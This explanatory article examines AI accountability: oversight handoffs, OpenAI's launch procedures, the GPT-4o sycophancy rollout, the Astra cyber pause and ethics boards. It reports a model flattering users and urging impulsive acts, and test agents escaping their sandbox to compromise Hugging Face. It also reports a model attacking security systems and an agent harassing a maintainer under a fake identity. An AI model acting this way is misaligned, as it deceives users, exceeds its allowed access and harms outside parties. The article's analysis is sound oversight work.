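# Accountability gaps between technical, ethical and legal oversight of AI

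## Technical, ethical and legal oversight and the handoffs between them

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI systems do, deciding whether companies ought to build or release them, and holding companies accountable for the harm that results. Engineers and safety researchers test the systems, ethics reviewers judge whether a product is acceptable, and legislators, regulators, courts and company lawyers set and enforce the rules. An accountability gap arises when a warning or duty passes from one of these groups to another and nobody is required to act on it.

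Technical oversight produces evidence. Engineers measure how often a system fails, attack it on purpose to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and monitor it after launch. The resulting failure rates, transcripts and bug reports do not settle whether the product should go on sale. Ethical oversight produces judgements. Members of an ethics board, or managers applying the company's written principles, conclude that the company should release the system, hold it back, or offer it only to some users. Legal oversight produces obligations, which carry a penalty if the company ignores them.

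Technical, ethical and legal oversight depend on one another. In a hypothetical case, a tester finds that a chatbot that answers questions about medicines sometimes recommends too large a dose for a child. A paediatrician on the company's review panel concludes that parents should not have the chatbot as it is, and a statute requires the company to sell only safe products. The paediatrician cannot judge the failure unless someone tells her about it, and a regulator needs the tester's results to enforce the statute.

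In a large AI company, evaluation and red-teaming teams usually test the systems, a responsible-AI team or review committee judges the ethical questions, and lawyers and compliance staff track the legal duties. Executives decide whether to launch. Outside the company, academics and independent evaluators also run tests, while legislators, regulators, standards bodies and judges make and apply the rules. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) adds auditors, whistleblowers, the press, professional norms and market forces. Some of these roles combine more than one kind of oversight. An auditor, for example, may run technical tests and then report against a legal standard.

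These groups do not always know much about each other's work. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 of them in technical roles, seven in legal roles and seven in roles that combine social and technical questions. Some practitioners were unaware of accountability standards or had no contact with them, a theme the researchers had not found in the 15 papers they reviewed beforehand. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common such practitioners are.

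Even when a duty is written into law, it can be unclear whom it binds. Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act deal with human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Accountable AI*, Constantino argues that accountability requires duties on both the developers who build a system and the deployers who use it, but acknowledges that some scholars and practitioners may read Article 14 as applying only to developers.

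### Handoffs

A handoff is the point where information, a decision or a duty passes from one overseer to another. Hospital staff use the word similarly. Macauley (2012), in *Responsibility for Patients after the Handoff*, discusses a doctor who takes over a ward after reading the charts the night before and discussing the patients' conditions with the outgoing doctor that morning. From then on she is responsible for the patients, including for anything the charts and the conversation left out.

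Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum, who study technology and its values, use "handoff" mainly for the passing of tasks between people and machines. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, they argue that when one type of component replaces another, as when AI takes over image labelling from human workers, the new component can do the same job and still change the ethics and politics of the whole system. Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019) apply this idea to self-driving cars in *Through the Handoff Lens*. They argue that the different transport models offered by technology companies, car makers and researchers have different political and ethical consequences for passengers. The idea also applies to handoffs between overseers. Moving a safety decision from a doctor to a lawyer may leave the procedure looking the same on paper while changing what the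 decision-maker notices and cares about.

### What accountability means

Accountability, as the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

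Scholars have disputed that last element, and some consider reporting, justifying and debating enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if no one imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman without formal powers to punish can still be very effective in winning redress. Consequences can include a fine, a ruined reputation or a veto by which the forum blocks the actor's decision. They may also come from a third party, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

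Under this definition, transparency falls short of accountability. A company that publishes its test results informs everyone, but no particular reader is responsible for questioning them, and the company doesn't have to reply to anyone who does. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) compares definitions from health care, politics and finance. These share the same core and specify that the forum may ultimately impose sanctions, demand changes and provide redress.

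The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, defines responsibility as having contributed to an outcome and accountability as having to answer for it or suffer sanctions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who answer for a harm, from liable parties, who compensate the victims. If the medicine chatbot harms a child, the engineer who chose careless training data is responsible, the head of product may have to explain the launch, and the company pays the family. Under strict liability, it pays even if nobody proves fault.

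Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be accountable without being responsible. Lechterman reports that several treat responsibility as a precondition for accountability. Nissenbaum treats it as sufficient but not necessary, since people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. Her view suits organisations better, because on the stricter view an executive could avoid answering for a mistake by showing that someone else made it.

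It also matters who an actor is accountable to. Lechterman cites a finding by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank is very accountable to the governments that authorise it but much less so to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a company can keep its investors fully informed without having to answer to its users.

### Many hands

In a large organisation, many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, so it is often difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Blaming only the organisation does not solve the problem, because then all the members are equally guilty or all go free, whatever each of them did. Blaming the person at the top often leads to a ritual of "taking responsibility" that has few consequences for the leader.

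In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) thinks that investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because if it excused one employee it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been sufficient to produce it. He also advises investigators to describe outcomes narrowly. They cannot trace all the environmental harm of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill to one person, but they may well be able to trace the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

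According to Thompson, the 9/11 Commission did the opposite. Its members chose not to assign individual blame, and their report stated that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. Readers could not tell which office to redesign to fix that handoff.

Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit, because the harm from a great disaster exceeds the sum of the individual faults. He proposes appointing overseers in advance who must monitor the organisation's structure and will be to blame if they neglect it. This adds people with more exact duties, but overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and they often come to depend on colleagues for that knowledge.

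Bovens calls the reverse situation the problem of many eyes. One organisation may answer to several forums that want different information and apply different criteria. The chatbot's maker might face a medical regulator, a data protection authority and the newspapers in the same week, and an answer that satisfies one might be useless to the others.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers as the cause. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues restated them for machine learning, where programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

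The first problem is "many hands", meaning that several parties contribute to one outcome. Suppose a bank's system unfairly refuses loans to people from one district. One company collected the data, another trained a general model on it, a third adapted the model, and the bank chose the cut-off score. The bias may have entered at any of these stages and grown at later ones.

Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability "bugs," meaning the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards for which no one is to blame. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94% accurate in tests but less accurate after launch. The developers call the drop a bug, but the cause may be their own negligence or a mismatch between the patients in the training data and those in the clinic.

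People can also blame the computer. If the same system achieves its 94%, the developers can tell a patient whose tumour it missed that it performed exactly as specified. That answer leaves out the fact that someone decided 94% was good enough. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A developer who cannot get away with one of these two excuses can switch to the other. Sometimes people blame the nearest human instead. A column on AIhub discusses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this person, the "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

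Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. For example, a vendor may profit from a model but refuse to let independent auditors examine it because it is a trade secret. If the vendor's terms of service also disclaim liability for any harm the model does, the customer bears the loss.

The barriers predate modern AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, uses them to analyse the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. After those accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration repaired a handoff by restructuring its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

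### Four questions to ask of a handoff

Bovens's definition and the barriers suggest four questions for any case in which a warning or a duty changes hands:

1. What did one overseer pass on to another?
2. Who had to receive it and answer?
3. Could that person stop or change the product?
4. What followed if nobody acted?

Suppose the tester of the medicine chatbot asks it 500 questions about fever medicine for children, and 12 of the answers exceed the safe dose. The company's report form has a single box for the pass rate, so she enters 97.6%. She records only in her notes that all 12 errors concern babies under six months, so the paediatrician receives an accurate figure without the detail needed to act on it.

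The tester's form goes to a shared inbox that the product manager, the ethics reviewer and a lawyer all read, and each can reasonably assume that another will reply. If the company's procedure required the head of medical safety to reply in writing within five days, the tester would know who owed her an answer. She would still not be a forum in Bovens's sense, because she can supply information but cannot impose consequences. Someone else, such as a release committee or a regulator, has to ask the head of medical safety what he did with her report.

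He may agree with her entirely but have no power to delay the launch, because that decision belongs to a vice-president who never saw the form. He is then accountable for a product he cannot change. If he can delay the launch, he can act on her finding.

The fourth question matters when he does nothing. He faces no consequences for staying silent if the launch goes ahead anyway, but his silence blocks the launch if the release committee requires his signed reply before approving it. Such a rule can work without anyone ever invoking it because, as Bovens points out, actors often anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust beforehand.

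The example is easier than most real ones because doctors already agree on the maximum dose. Lechterman argues that accountability is mainly a way to check compliance with standards that people have settled, and that it cannot supply those standards. Reviewers have no reference table for how far a chatbot should go in consoling a lonely teenager, so someone has to decide that before anyone can be held accountable for ignoring the decision.

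### Three ways a handoff fails

Lechterman names two conditions for accountability. The parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and the party that owes the account must be able to give it. A gap appears where either condition systematically fails. For handoffs, it helps to group the failures slightly differently, by how far information gets from one form of oversight to the next.

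Sometimes nobody reports a problem outside the engineering department. The tester mentions the wrong doses to her team leader, and he adjusts the chatbot's instructions. They may be hiding the problem, or they may just be diligent about fixing it. According to the AIhub column, the people around an automated system continually correct its mistakes, and the AI then gets the credit for being reliable. A nurse who catches every wrong dose before it reaches a patient also removes the evidence that the chatbot gives wrong doses.

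In other cases the ethics panel has all the information it needs, but the company does not have to follow its advice. The panel receives the tester's full notes and advises a delay, and the company launches on schedule without breaking any rule. More testing would not have changed this outcome.

Handoffs are hardest when nobody exists yet to receive them. The tester might want to warn a regulator and find that none has authority over general-purpose chatbots that happen to give medical advice, or that the law refers to a technical standard that nobody has written. Nguyen and colleagues make the strongest claim about such cases, arguing that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible because nobody in them can answer, submit to judgement and bear consequences. They applied 20 diagnostic questions of their own to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that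 carries out long tasks with little supervision, and detected 17 of their 20 conditions. They chose OpenClaw partly because one such agent had attacked the maintainer of a software project who rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Because of this choice, the score does not show how the typical AI product would fare.

Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about harms that pass through many hands, and regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. The two views are closer than they look, because Nguyen and colleagues think effort is futile only while the arrangement stays as it is, and they allow that changing it can make accountability possible. For example, a rule that every agent must have a registered human operator would have given the maintainer someone to complain to.

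## Warnings and sign-off inside the company before a launch

Before a company launches an AI system, a warning from the person who ran a test has to reach the person who can stop the launch. At a large developer, staff evaluate the system, then either compare the result with a threshold or rely on the opinion of experienced reviewers. Someone turns this into a recommendation, and a named executive decides whether to launch or wait. A warning can fail because nobody ran the relevant test, because the executive overruled the reviewers, or because the people who should have objected signed off.

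### OpenAI's route from test to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company, which makes ChatGPT, handles the gravest risks from its models. It is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens a route without precedent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

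Staff begin with automated tests. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff gather the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from several parts of the company. The panel also considers how reliable the tests were. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack on the model by human experts or a laboratory study by outsiders.

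A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before launch. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The panel then recommends launch, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards or different release conditions. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

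On paper, this tells staff what to write down and who has to read it, two questions that the medicine chatbot's maker left open. The weak point is that the CEO can reject the panel's recommendation or decide without consulting the panel. OpenAI states explicitly that the panel cannot "filibuster".

There is a reasonable case for that rule. A panel that could delay a launch by asking for one more test would have power over the product without being accountable for the delay. A single decider is also easier to hold accountable than a committee. But the CEO's office also appoints the panel's chair and members, and the members serve one-year terms, so a member who objects too often can expect to be replaced.

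The board of directors is better placed than the panel to hold the CEO to account. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision to launch. In Bovens's terms, the board is the forum and the panel is only an adviser. But the directors can't use their power unless they learn that the CEO and the panel disagreed. OpenAI commits to recording the panel's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, but the framework doesn't require a rejected recommendation to go straight to the board. Such a requirement would alert the directors to disagreements without changing the CEO's authority.

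A warning may also concern a subject that the procedure leaves out. In a revision of the framework dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company left it to its usage policies and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. A chatbot's personality falls outside the framework for the same reason. Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began to release an update with a flawed personality.

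### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a detailed first-hand account of how a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o passed review. The company began rolling out this version on 24 April 2025, finished the next day, and published the account a week later. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT‑4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair.

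OpenAI trains its models to write answers that score well on several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

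OpenAI then ran automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which they called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

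The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

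OpenAI had favourable numbers, but some of its testers were uneasy. It decided to launch, and later called that "the wrong call".

The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. A model that has learned to please users will do well on a test of whether they like it, so the A/B test was almost certain to miss this fault, however many users took part. The testers' unease was the only evidence before launch that pointed to the problem.

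The decision to launch is easier to criticise in hindsight. Testers often dislike a change of tone, and a company that shelved every update on a hunch would release very little. The testers also did not identify the fault as sycophancy. They might have noticed it if they had filled in a form with a box for it, and OpenAI already had a reason to provide one, since its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company had settled the ethical question, but no engineer had turned the answer into a test that could stop a launch.

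OpenAI described what the testers reported, and it plainly had the power to hold the update back. But it did not identify who received and weighed the testers' doubts, which leaves one of the four questions in the previous section almost unanswered. "We decided to launch" does not tell a reader which office to redesign, the same fault Thompson found in the 9/11 Commission's report.

OpenAI reacted quickly after the launch. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from user feedback and internal signals that the model had a problem the company had not tested for before release. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

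OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even without exact measurements and even when A/B tests looked good. Staff would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. The company would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the opinions of people who had used the model, and in some cases invite volunteers to try a model early. It had not announced this update in advance, and its release notes had contained little detail, so it promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

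OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour matters most. To keep it, the company must resolve doubts like the testers' before launch. But OpenAI did not specify how many doubtful testers would be enough to block a launch, or who would decide. As with voluntary pledges in general, the company also remained the only judge of whether it had kept its promise.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In the GPT-4o case the company overrode some reviewers' doubts, but at Meta the reviewers themselves approved faulty chatbot rules. Reuters reported in August 2025 on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them.

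All three kinds of oversight took part in this sign-off, so the usual remedy of adding a missing department would have changed nothing. A likelier weakness is that a signature doesn't show what the signatory checked. A lawyer may check whether a rule breaks a statute, an engineer whether a model can follow it, and a policy specialist whether it matches the company's other rules. Each can sign in good faith, assuming that a colleague has thought about children. This is the problem of many hands again, even though there is a record of who signed.

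Nguyen and colleagues use the term "accountability sink" for a structure, such as a dense bureaucracy, that absorbs blame until nobody can tell who is accountable. A page of signatures can do this, since every signatory can point to the others. Meta could reduce the risk by recording beside each signature the question that person had answered. Someone would then have to sign a written answer to "Is this acceptable for a thirteen-year-old user?", and everyone who signed later would see if it was missing.

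The correction also came from outside, after a journalist asked a question, whereas four internal approvals had not led to one. Meta could make the change at once, so no technical obstacle had prevented it earlier.

### The Astra slowdown of August 2026

OpenAI's Astra model may be a case where a threshold worked. News outlets reported a pause after a "Critical" rating, but OpenAI's own posts describe a more complicated sequence of events that began with an accident.

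In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while engineers improved the isolation and monitoring of its research systems.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert judgement. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended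 targets from a single general instruction.

OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) likewise described a pause in "some" internal work. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

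Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's workloads did not yet have the new controls, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally rated the model Critical, the first to reach that level. It also judged the safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

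The wording of 7 August is the strongest evidence that the threshold mattered. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, so the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to continue, whereas in the GPT-4o decision it had fallen on those with doubts. The threshold also had some effects that the Hugging Face accident cannot explain. Before 7 August, OpenAI required its new monitoring for training and evaluations that used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose, and it gave the possible Critical rating as the reason.

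The slowdown and its expense also count in the threshold's favour, because a safety rule that never delays anything is hard to tell apart from one that nobody applies. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored.

Other facts weaken the case. OpenAI did less than its April 2025 framework required. The framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and on 18 August, with Astra already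 near or over the Critical threshold, it was still planning to revise the framework. The company therefore worked out what a Critical model needed while it was already training one, and then judged for itself that it had met those requirements.

OpenAI can argue that its stricter controls were the missing standard, so work that met them no longer had to stop and the framework required only a partial pause. The argument has some merit, but it makes the rule much easier to satisfy than the word "halt" suggests, because the company can write the standard and resume work on the same day.

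The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56% of cases when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other layers, such as classifiers and account monitoring, to catch the rest. Tests cannot settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the framework, the CEO or a delegate makes that decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's three posts about Astra mention neither the group's recommendation nor who made the decision.

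A smaller rule from the same month is a better model for handoffs. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies the message, who receives it, what they can do and how long they have. Because three teams receive the alarm, each could wait for another to act, but waiting should lead to a pause, so people who want the work to continue have a reason to respond.

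This kind of rule suits an alarm about a running program, which people can switch off and on again. It is harder to apply to a launch, because a competitor may be about to release a similar product and executives have often announced a date. Under OpenAI's own framework, the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly, judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

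### When companies move or split review teams

Thresholds depend on people who know how to run the tests and have a manager to report the results to. Companies often reorganize these staff, and a handoff can disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

In 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, so the principles remained in force, but designers no longer had that team's help in applying them.

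OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. This kind of research depends on computing power, so a team without it can raise concerns but can't produce much evidence for them.

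OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026, merging safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would run both. One advantage of such a merger is that safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can change how the company trains it, whereas a separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished. In August OpenAI described such a change, applying its alignment methods (techniques for making a model behave as intended) at more stages of training.

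When one executive heads both research and safety, that person can single-handedly settle a dispute between them over a deadline, and the CEO may never know about it. The same executive also has to answer for the speed of research. If research and safety have separate chiefs, the dispute reaches the CEO, who hears both arguments.

A second report followed within weeks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both the newspaper's account and OpenAI's reply. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and called this streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. Nobody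 appeared to have lost a job.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin acknowledged that she should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing, and noted that no one disputed that each subject had been assigned to senior staff.

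The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. Three specialists who report to the same head of safety can do everything a team did, provided somebody still compares their results. The practical question is who would notice a danger that spans two subjects, such as a model whose hacking skills would help it steal biological data. Constantin judged that no single team now held the whole picture. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does, but the company did not name her as the person responsible for catastrophic risk until after a newspaper reported that the team was gone.

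The timing supports OpenAI to some extent. The company raised the alarm over Astra on 7 August, about a week after the reported disbanding, so somebody was still running the cyber evaluations and taking the results to people who could act on them. But one week is too short to show much about how the arrangement will work for a less visible risk, or after the specialists who remember the old routine have left.

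Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and into its global affairs division, further from the engineers, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

Distance from the laboratory can make a team more independent but less informed. A reviewer who doesn't report to the head of a product has less to lose by criticising it. But people in another division tend to hear about a model only when its makers choose to tell them, which may be too late to influence it. The team's independence is also incomplete, since a division that represents the company to governments has its own reasons to prefer good news. Whether the move turns out well depends above all on whether the team keeps its right to test unreleased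 models and whether anyone must answer its objections.

### Launch pressure and unclear responsibility

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and he blamed its culture rather than a missing rule. He wanted frontier laboratories to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

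Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the systems' abilities. OpenAI had defended part of the practice after the GPT-4o episode, arguing that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes of tone. Robinson and OpenAI can both be right about different products. A company can restore the earlier version of an overly flattering chatbot in a day, but a model that finds unknown flaws in other companies' software may do damage that no rollback repairs. OpenAI itself requires safeguards before it releases such models.

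Robinson is one person who left because he disagreed with his employer, but interviews with people in ordinary companies suggest that his complaint is not unique to OpenAI. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, at firms with a few dozen to more than 100,000 employees. Thirteen described a rush to adopt AI without proper attention to the risks. Six reported too little time or money to find and correct bias, and six described a conflict between fairness and profit.

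Ten of the 15 complained that departments worked in isolation and communicated badly, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Ten felt they had to trust blindly that outside suppliers complied with the rules. A company that buys its model can have an excellent internal sign-off process and still lack the information that process needs, because another firm ran the tests.

The researchers found their interviewees through their own professional networks. The group included no machine-learning engineers, but it did include people in customer support, marketing and product design, who see failures that might be missed in a laboratory. The figures are best read as a list of problems that experienced staff recognise, not as a reliable estimate of how common those problems are across the industry.

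The 27 interviews that Nguyen and colleagues reanalysed help to separate two ways in which oversight weakens over time. Sometimes people can't keep up with a system while they are checking it, and sometimes accountability decays gradually. Faster tests may help with the first problem, and OpenAI adopted automated evaluations partly because it was releasing models more often. But faster tests do nothing for the second problem. A team that loses its leader one year, its computing power the next and its place in the organisation the year after may never miss a test, yet have nobody left who would take a bad result to the CEO.

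Many companies respond to unclear responsibility by creating a new committee. Of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed, three mentioned AI councils or steering committees. All three were also among the ten who wanted clearer lines of responsibility, so the committees had evidently not settled who was accountable.

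## Ethics boards that can only advise

Some AI companies ask outsiders, such as professors, lawyers, doctors or former police officers, to judge whether a product is acceptable. They sit on what the company calls an ethics board, an advisory council or a review panel. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a collective body whose purpose is to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Outside members don't rely on the company for their careers, unlike the in-house ethics teams that Microsoft and Google have cut or moved. But they usually see only what the company shows them, and the company can ignore their advice.

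### How a company sets up a board

A company first decides whether to set up the board internally or externally. The choice involves the same trade-off between inside knowledge and independence as Google's decision to move its responsibility team. Management can dissolve an internal board at any time, whereas an external board is a separate organisation or a group of people under contract.

Schuett and colleagues consider the first appointments especially important, because choosing the wrong people can make a board fail before it starts work. They often favour a formation committee with the time and expertise to choose well. After that, the board should pick its own new members, since a company that picks them can gradually steer the board. The company should be able to remove a member only for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because it disliked a decision.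 OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would not meet this standard, because the CEO's office appoints its members.

Board members also need information and the time to use it. A company can withhold facts, exaggerate the good ones, send documents late or bury the important page in a long file. Members can check what they are told by talking to employees and reading internal audits, but part-time advisers may not have the time. Axon, a police technology company, held two official meetings of its ethics board a year, with informal contact in between. It paid each member $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting attended, and travel expenses. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has an annual budget of $20 million. Meta pays the money into a trust several years ahead so that it is harder to use as leverage over the board.

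The company may also promise to consult the board before making certain decisions. Without such a promise, members may learn of a product from the newspapers. The right to call a meeting matters too, because a board that meets only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency.

A company can agree by contract to follow an external board's decisions, but the worst legal consequence of breaking that contract is liability for the breach. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board with binding powers. Those powers covered the moderation of posts, so the board could not stop the launch of an AI system. The researchers expect few companies to accept a binding board because it would take power from management. The law may also limit how much power a company can give away. An advisory board has to rely on publishing its advice, members' threats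 to resign, or pressure from employees and shareholders.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers, body cameras and the software in which many police forces store evidence. In 2018 it set up the Axon AI Ethics Board, a group of outside experts, to advise it on AI products. The board stated in its first report that its job was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products". The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the board's meetings, did its research and drafted its reports. The centre's founder, Barry Friedman, chaired the board.

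The board spent its first year on whether body cameras should recognise faces. Members concluded that the technology was not reliable enough and were particularly worried by evidence that it worked less well for some races and genders. They asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected. The company probably gave something up by agreeing not to develop face recognition, since its founder and CEO, Smith (2025), recalls in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that police agencies wanted the feature.

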